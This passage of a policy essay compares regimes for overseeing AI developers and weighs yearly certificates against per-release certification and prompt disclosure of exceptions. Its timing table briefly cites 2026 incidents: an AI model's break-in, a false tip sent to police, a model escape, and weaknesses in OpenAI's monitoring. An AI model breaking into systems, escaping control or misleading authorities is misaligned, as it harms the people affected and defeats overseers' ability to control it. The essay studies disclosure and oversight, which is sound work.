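| Standards enforced by the government | Inspectors and government testers | Suspending the developer's operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Outside assessor | Revoking the approval | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside assessor and an industry committee | Removing the certification and publishing the failure | Medium-low | Medium-low |
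| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | None | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they concern security, such as protecting models from theft, more than safety in general. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the PhRMA Code. Like RAND's industry certification, the Code has a public list, but it doesn't require an audit or provide for removing a company, so it belongs somewhere between the bottom two rows.

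Industry certification has advantages. Mitch and colleagues suggest that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them, and that their engineers know which controls are practical. But participation is voluntary, so the organizers might keep the standards low to avoid driving companies away.

The certificate of conduct could also fit into a stricter system. Under both the government standards and the industry certification, a developer would start by registering its model and submitting a self-assessment. A list of exceptions signed by the chief executive would be a good self-assessment, because it would show the auditor where to look first.

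### Every year, every release or every exception?

Developers can release new models every few weeks, so a yearly certificate can lag well behind them. If Example AI released a model every six weeks and skipped a test in early February, the public would learn about it the following January, after about eight newer models had come out. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

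METR's testers examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI announced a revised system on August 18, and METR published its findings on October 22. The findings were still useful, but they described an earlier system.

A developer could instead certify each release, or disclose each exception soon after discovering it. The table compares these options with a yearly certificate, assuming a 15-day deadline for disclosure and a certificate that covers unauthorized actions as well as breaches of the framework.

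| Event in 2026 | Certificate for each release | Yearly certificate | Disclosure within 15 days of discovery | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-in in January | No help if the release came before the discovery in August | January 2027 | By mid-September at the latest | September 9 |
| False tip in Philadelphia | No help, since the model was already on sale | January 2027 | Depends on when Anthropic found the tip | Police learned on October 7 |
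| Escape on September 20 | Only if OpenAI releases the model | January 2027 | By October 5 | September 25 |
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Perhaps at the next release | January 2027 | By late August | October 22 |

Prompt disclosure is the fastest option in most of these cases, though the companies sometimes moved even faster. Publishing a security weakness before anyone has fixed it may be unwise, so a developer could give the details to its auditor or a regulator and tell the public later.

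Its main flaw is that the deadline runs from the day of discovery, which favors developers that don't look for problems. A yearly certificate is most useful here because it can cover how thoroughly the company looked and whether it has disclosed everything it found. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix for audits, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

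A certificate for each release works best for tests that must be done before customers get the model. By itself, it would miss models that only the company's own staff use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release, so a named person could sign at each review. That person should probably be the head of safety, because a chief executive who had to sign 18 certificates a year would soon stop reading them.
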